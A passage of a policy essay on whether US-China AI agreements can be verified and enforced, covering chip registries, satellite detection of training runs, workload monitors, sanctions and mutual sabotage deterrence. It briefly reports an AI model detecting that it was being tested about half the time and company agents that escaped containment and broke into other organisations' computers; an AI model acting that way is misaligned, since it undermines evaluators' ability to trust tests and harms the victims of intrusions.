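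A larger US lead in AI does not seem to have made China more willing to agree. On Epoch AI's index, the gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024. That month the US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva, and announced no agreement. The September and November 2026 understandings came when most estimates put the lead at six or seven months. When China signed the Bletchley declaration, no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, which put China at least seven months behind.

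These few cases can't rule out an effect. Models were much less capable in May 2024, so Beijing had less reason to fear them or to worry about being behind. Washington has also never offered China a clear exchange of technology for limits on AI. But a country can't use its lead to set norms that its own government doesn't want. The United States went from proposing international declarations to rejecting many of them after Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. Changes in the lead don't explain that shift either, because the United States remained ahead throughout.

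## Whether violations can be detected

None of the AI agreements between the United States and China lets either country check what the other is doing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had the same weakness, since it banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had already given up its own in 1969, so complying required little of it. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but had no right to visit the site, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992.

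If nobody can check whether countries are following a rule, only those that would have acted that way anyway will follow it. Even they may not follow it for long, because a country that can't tell whether its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that an agreement is unlikely to change states' behavior much if violations can't be detected.

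To check whether a country is obeying a limit on AI, inspectors would have to find out how much compute it has, what it uses that compute for, and how its finished systems behave. They have the most experience with problems like the first.

### Counting chips

Nuclear treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each side's inspectors watched the other do it. Inspectors were also stationed outside one missile factory in each country to check what left it. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, though inspections stopped in 2020. On some visits, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads.

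AI chips are much easier to hide than missiles, but they come from very few factories. An international registry could record each chip's owner and location as it leaves the factory, and inspectors could check random samples until the chips are scrapped. This needs little new technology. But China would have to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips, and the registry would miss any older chips that their owners didn't declare. Smugglers can also falsify records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest.

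Location checks would make false records harder to keep. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because many things can delay a signal. The method fails if someone extracts the key. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips.

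Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses cameras that show whether anyone has interfered with them. It also checks buildings for hidden rooms during construction. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that this kind of access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence.

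Inspections work only at sites that inspectors know about. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA regularly visited its declared sites. The agency later gained wider rights of access, but as Baker and colleagues point out, it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own inspectors.

### What a training run looks like from outside

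A big enough training run is hard to hide. Suppose a country wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the training run uses only 40% of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data. The number of chips it needs is

5 × 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

A data center with about 140,000 AI chips draws about 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 160,000 American homes. That assumes 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment. The site needs heavy power lines to bring in the electricity and large cooling equipment because nearly all of it turns into heat. Satellites can photograph both the power lines and the cooling equipment.

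Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt AI data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have rows of cooling towers. A one-megawatt site, however, can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

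Electricity records can help identify data centres because they use about the same amount of power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and a cheating government can withhold the records.

More efficient training methods make a violation harder to see. The table assumes the same chips and the same 100 days throughout:

| Operations in the training run | Chips | Power | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it? |
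|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | Yes |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW | Yes |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 14,500 | 20 MW | Probably |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,450 | 2 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | No |

If training becomes ten times as efficient, the country can build the same model with 14,500 chips and 20 megawatts in 100 days, or with 10 megawatts in 200 days. A second tenfold gain would cut the 100-day run to two megawatts. If efficiency triples every year, each tenfold gain takes about two years, so a treaty with a fixed limit on compute would soon permit models it was meant to prevent. Lowering the limit would keep those models illegal but make violations harder to detect.

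Some proposals already set limits too low for satellites to help detect violations. Two that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size needs only about 290 chips for 100 days.

A country could also spread the chips out, for example by dividing the 145,000 among 100 sites that would each draw two megawatts. The sites would have to exchange data over long distances, which slows training, but Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at training this way. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that dispersed training will be almost as efficient as training at one site.

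Spreading chips across many sites doesn't reduce the number the country has to obtain, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. But 145,000 chips are less than 1% of the world's stock. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought more than four times that much computing power into China by the end of 2025. Chip records would have to become much more accurate to rule out a secret run of this size.

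Underground sites and ordinary-looking factories are more obvious places to hide a large data centre, but some people worry about the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that power and cooling would be manageable there, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 145,000 chips would be interrupted about every 20 minutes. Building the site would also require power-cable ships. There are perhaps 20 to 30 of these in the world, and other countries can track them.

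### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a perfect count of a country's chips doesn't show whether the country is using them to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. One solution is for each chip to run only approved system software and sign a record of each job, which inspectors could compare with what the operator declared.

A reporting feature built into the chips would give inspectors the most direct view, but the operator would keep the chips in its own building and have plenty of time to attack them. The United States and China would also each have to trust a reporting feature in the other's chips, including Huawei's. Existing chips may not be secure enough and might have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

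Separate devices may be easier to trust because they can be simple enough for both sides to take apart. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install some of them within months. In one version, devices on a data centre's network produce a digital fingerprint of all the traffic. The operator later brings the full data to a neutral data centre that both countries guard, where the fingerprint proves the data are the originals. Inspectors' software then reruns randomly chosen parts of the work and checks whether the results match.

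Random checks can catch a lot of cheating. If 5% of the record is false and inspectors test 100 pieces, the chance that they miss every false piece is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes they can recognise a false piece, and Baker and colleagues warn that a skilled operator might forge records that pass.

The neutral data centre is also meant to protect secrets. Someone who sees a company's training code and model weights could copy its most valuable product, whereas an inspector who counts the warheads on a missile doesn't learn how to build one.

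A simpler method is to monitor the current supplied to a chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a working prototype that uses a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia chip. A program learned the patterns of current when the chip was idle or running a finished model, then flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, even when Kimpson tried to disguise the training in five ways. In a separate test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

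Two earlier studies had instead taught programs to recognise training from examples. The programs were 97% and 98% accurate, but in one study the detection rate fell to 43% against a disguise the program hadn't seen. Kimpson's method avoids that problem because it needs no examples of cheating. However, it does need honest recordings of permitted work, and an operator who corrupts them can keep the monitor from detecting cheating without setting off an alarm.

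The prototype is far from ready for use in a treaty. Kimpson used a very small model and didn't test against an operator who adapts to the monitor. The prototype also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 145,000 chips would produce about 16,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips changing their behaviour together, but nobody has shown that this works on a large cluster. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers.

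Harack and colleagues conclude that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. If that effort had begun when they published in July 2025, it would finish in 2030, two years after Anthropic expects transformative AI. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for one of the leading approaches to verification in 2024.

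### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Governments could start using people as sources almost immediately. Inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their answers, and a treaty could give employees a safe, confidential way to report violations. Intelligence agencies could also recruit informants or intercept messages without the other country's consent.

A secret AI project is more likely to be revealed when more people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. With 30 people, it is 26%. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

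But a 1% chance may be much too high in a country that watches its scientists closely. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to defect from the Soviet biological weapons programme, reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. If each of the programme's tens of thousands of staff had had a 1% chance of talking, someone should have talked almost at once. Many workers knew only their own part of the programme, and those who knew more had good reason to fear the state. The same would apply to a secret Chinese AI project and, to a lesser extent, a classified American one.

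### Weapons, open weights and secret research

Inspectors can test a finished model, but they also have to confirm that it is the one in use and that it behaves the same way outside the test. Software can help confirm which model is in use without revealing its weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Confirming that the model behaves the same way outside the test is harder, because it may detect that it is being tested, as OpenAI's Astra did about half the time.

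Rules on autonomous weapons are even harder to verify. A drone that needs a person's approval to attack and one that chooses its own targets may be physically identical. An inspector could examine the drone's software, but its owner could replace that software hours later. No army wants to show a rival how its weapons find their targets. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on such weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of work. Neither government could therefore easily check whether the other was following the Shenzhen understanding about human involvement in military operations. Counting drones would be easier, but a limit on their number wouldn't keep a person in control of them.

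Publishing a model's weights is the easiest violation to detect, because anyone can see it, but it can't be undone. The developer can take the files off its website but can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded, and inspectors can't monitor every computer that might run one. A rule on open-weight models would therefore have to require tests before publication. Limits on chips could still restrict how widely someone runs a large model, but many harmful uses require running only a few copies.

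Secret research leaves fewer traces than a big training run. A small team might test a better training method on a few hundred chips, and that method could later make a forbidden model small enough to train unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate ways to check compliance with limits on research. Some are for finding secret projects, and others are for monitoring known laboratories and their chips. The field is still at an early stage, and it may have only a few years to develop these methods.

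The best evidence about research would come from people who work inside the laboratories. Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step" in verifying any promise to slow down, but acknowledges that verifying compliance by authoritarian governments would be difficult. Verifying Western compliance would be difficult too, because Beijing would want evaluators it trusts inside Anthropic, which is already trying to stop Chinese companies from training on Claude's answers.

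## Whether a rival can be made to comply

Inspectors who catch a country breaking an agreement can only report it. Another government then has to impose penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating, or offer rewards that make compliance more attractive.

### Denial and conditional pressure

The United States can use its control of chips in two ways. One is denial, which means withholding chips from China whatever it does. The other is conditional pressure, which means letting China have chips only while it accepts and complies with a limit on AI. Denial works without China's consent, but it gives China no reason to change its behavior.

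Conditional pressure depends on four things. Let b be the value of the chips to China, c the cost of complying, q the chance that Washington delivers if China complies, and r the fraction of the chips' value that China can get without complying. China gains from the deal if

(q − r) × b > c

Suppose China values the chips on offer at 10 and would give up 4 by complying. If it thinks Washington is 80% likely to deliver, the deal has an expected value of 8. But if China could get half the chips' value anyway, through smuggling and foreign rentals, the deal adds only 3, which is less than it would give up, so it refuses. If better enforcement cuts what China can get without a deal to a fifth of the chips' value, the deal adds 6, so it accepts. Strict controls therefore make China more willing to comply, as well as denying it chips. But if Washington's policy is never to sell, the chance of delivery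 is zero and China has no reason to accept any deal.

Giving China more chips as a reward for complying would reduce the American lead. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling the compute of Chinese laboratories would shorten that lead by about three months. A reward big enough to interest Beijing could eliminate much of a seven-month lead.

Renting out computing power would ease this conflict, because the operator of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer almost at once, while Washington can't recall chips it has sold. The licensing rule of November 2026 could let Washington offer rented access in return for limits, although officials wrote it to keep Chinese companies out.

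### What Washington can withhold or offer

Chip controls have so far worked better at denying China chips than at pressuring it to comply. In Anthropic's paper on 2028, an executive at a Chinese cloud company calls the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". But when Washington let Nvidia sell its H20 chip again in 2025, Beijing rejected it. Chinese companies may badly want chips that their government won't make concessions to get. And when Washington traded chip access that summer, it wanted rare earths in return rather than limits on AI.

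Controls on chipmaking machines are more flexible, because the machines already in Chinese factories need foreign parts and maintenance. Washington could block both and restore them if China complied. Washington would need help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the machines. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, says that American controls dragged both countries into the dispute.

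Sanctions have forced a Chinese company to comply at least once. In April 2018 Washington barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a telecoms company that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main business within a month. Washington lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, replaced its board and accepted outside compliance monitors. Huawei, which Washington blacklisted in 2019, had no comparable way to get its restrictions lifted. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, and it went on to build the chip business that now supplies Chinese AI companies.

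Washington could also offer to share the benefits of AI. In 1994 it promised North Korea fuel oil and two nuclear reactors if the country froze its plutonium production. Inspectors confirmed that the freeze held for eight years. But the fuel often came late, the reactors were never finished, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later.

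Another weakness of offering American AI is that early access would save Chinese companies only the six or seven months they already take to match American models. A longer lead would make the offer more valuable, but Washington would have more to lose by sharing its AI.

### The June 2026 suspension

Washington's most drastic restriction on access to AI models affected its allies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality on shared cloud systems, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

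Officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right. Still, the order showed that Washington can use export law to take a model off the market, even though it has no formal power to approve releases.

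NATO lost its access without notice. Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with the European Union's cybersecurity agency days earlier, and now Brussels had to negotiate with the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported. Washington lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

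*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the shutdown as the first time Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreigners' access to American AI. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians from rival parties in France, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined calls for European "AI sovereignty". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* expects more such disputes as models improve and proposes a transatlantic forum to settle them.

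A threat to cut off access is strongest against the countries that rely on American models, most of them friendly. China has its own models, and its companies mostly reach Claude through fraudulent accounts. Each cut-off also gives customers a reason to keep a substitute ready, such as a model from France's Mistral or a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can switch off remotely. The damage to alliances seems to have been limited, since nine partners still signed the US declaration on AI supply chains in November.

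### China's counter-levers

China can also withhold goods the United States needs. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China, then lifted those restrictions when China agreed to approve more exports.

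The second round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October Beijing added five more rare earths to its controls. It also claimed the right to require licences for goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year. It kept the April ones but promised to make licences easier to get. The United States suspended its ownership rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

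China made the United States suspend a national security rule, which American officials had long described as outside trade bargaining. But it didn't regain the right to buy Nvidia's best chips or extreme ultraviolet machines, and its control of rare earths didn't stop the United States from restricting rented chips in November 2026. Each country can make the other back down from a new measure, but neither has made the other accept a limit on its AI.

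China's lever also works faster. A missing magnet can stop a car factory within weeks, whereas a shortage of chips slows AI development over months or years. Both levers should weaken as the United States and its allies build refineries and China builds chip factories. According to the Cairo Review, Western countries will have to recreate entire supply chains for critical minerals, which would be slow and expensive.

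### Mutual assured AI malfunction

China might also threaten to sabotage American AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that such threats could keep the peace. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has four premises:

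1. A country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could dominate every other country, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. Its rivals wouldn't trust it to hold back, and would risk a conflict to avoid being dominated.
3. Rivals can see such a project coming and disrupt it. They could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes.
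4. A country that expects sabotage will avoid the most threatening step, "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people.

If this is right, the follower can enforce a limit on the leader. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants might then provoke an attack.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the first premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that progress may stay gradual, that China could steal the leading model, and that nuclear forces could survive an attack by superintelligent AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a gap of a few months could become enormous once recursive self-improvement began, and that a state can't stake its security on AI companies being wrong about what they are building. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk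 of an AI Race*, warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

The third premise is that rivals can observe each other's AI development. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can track chips and data centres but may miss a better training method, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek released R1. A rival could also mistake a new cloud service for a dangerous project and attack it.

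*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't solve the problem of knowing what to sabotage.

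It is also hard to set a threshold, because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. By August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and it isn't obvious at what share Beijing should have objected. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at full automation, and expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years. According to MIRI's essay, that line is too late because a mistake would leave almost no time to respond.

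Hendrycks and Khoja add that vague red lines can still deter. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a rival deciding whether to attack an AI project would have to guess both where the line was and whether anyone had crossed it.

Sabotage could also start a war without stopping the project. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If laboratories became very hard to hack, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI*. According to MIRI's essay, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges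 it could have hit.

The threat of sabotage may also give a rival little incentive to stop. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that a country that halts its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is destroyed. On that reasoning, a threatened country may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. This objection is weaker if halting persuades the other side to halt too, or if continuing brings wider attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be useful even against a determined rival, because defending against it takes money and engineers away from research.

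MAIM also conflicts with the Western strategy's need for security. It works only if AI projects remain vulnerable, and foreign agents who can sabotage a laboratory can probably also steal from it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two RAND researchers, instead recommends making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it achieves little.

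### What enforcement has achieved before

Five precedents show which demands states have managed to enforce, and how.

| Case | Demand | Target | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control of atomic energy | Mainly the Soviet Union | An offer backed by a monopoly on the bomb | Soviet refusal |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1970 | No new nuclear-armed states | Members without the bomb | Inspections, civilian technology, sanctions, pressure from allies | Mostly successful, but North Korea left and built bombs |
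| COCOM, 1949–1994 | No sales of sensitive technology to communist countries | Companies in member countries | Export licences and penalties | Slower Soviet access, with leaks |
| Cyber-theft accord, 2015 | No state hacking to help companies | China and the United States | Indictments and threatened sanctions | Less Chinese hacking, then new violations |
| Syrian chemical weapons, 2013 | Declare and destroy them | Syria | Threatened air strikes, Russian pressure, inspectors | 1,300 tonnes destroyed, some kept or rebuilt |

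The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States wanted to keep its bombs until international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. The plan also denied the great powers a veto over punishments. China could raise similar objections to a deal that required it to accept inspectors before it received chips.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most successful of the five, but American pressure worked best on countries that relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States threatened to reconsider its support for South Korea, which then gave up plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Iran was much harder to hold to a deal. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and inspectors reported that it was complying. But the United States left the agreement in 2018,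 and Iran began to break the limits the next year.

COCOM, a committee of the United States and its allies, only withheld technology from the Soviet Union. It asked nothing of the Soviets, and its members enforced the rules against their own companies. After Japan's Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviets tools for making quieter submarine propellers, Washington banned the company's products from the American market for three years. Chip controls work in much the same way, and they can succeed without changing Beijing's mind.

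The 2015 accord is the closest precedent for making China itself comply. The security company FireEye found that Chinese break-ins fell sharply, but the decline had begun a year before the accord, perhaps because of American indictments or because Xi was reorganising the army. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The demand was also narrow, since it left both countries free to spy for national security.

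Syria gave up most of its declared chemical weapons because it was threatened with an attack it couldn't resist and its president could comply and stay in power. Even so, a sarin attack there killed more than 80 people in 2017. No American president could threaten China in a similar way without risking nuclear war.

### Does a bigger lead help?

Anthropic expects a large lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing. Triolo disagrees in The Cairo Review, arguing that the controls have blocked any international safety regime and made a conflict over Taiwan more likely. He also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

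The history of nuclear arms control fits Triolo's view better. The Soviet Union rejected international control when the United States had a monopoly, and first agreed to limit its long-range missiles in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. But by then each side could count the other's missiles by satellite and relations had improved, so parity may not have been the main reason. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is already set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a campaign to widen the lead could push China into that race.

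Both arguments can be partly right. In the inequality above, a bigger lead raises b, because American technology is worth more to a country that is far behind. But it may lower q, because a weak China couldn't punish the United States for taking China's concessions and then breaking its word. A lead would persuade China to negotiate only if the offer came with a guarantee, such as chips delivered in stages as inspectors confirmed each step, and the United States has not offered one.

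The United States has also given other countries reasons to doubt its word. It left the Iran deal while Iran was complying, and in 2026 it cut off allies' access to AI models without notice. The conduct of its companies is a further problem. In 2015 the United States and China both endorsed a United Nations norm that states shouldn't knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks, but in 2026 four American companies admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

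Unlike a state's hacking campaign, those break-ins were accidents, and the companies disclosed them. But if an escaped agent broke into a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might not be able to tell an accident from an attack. They would also have little reason to accept penalties for Chinese developers while American companies faced none for breaking their promises to contain their own agents.
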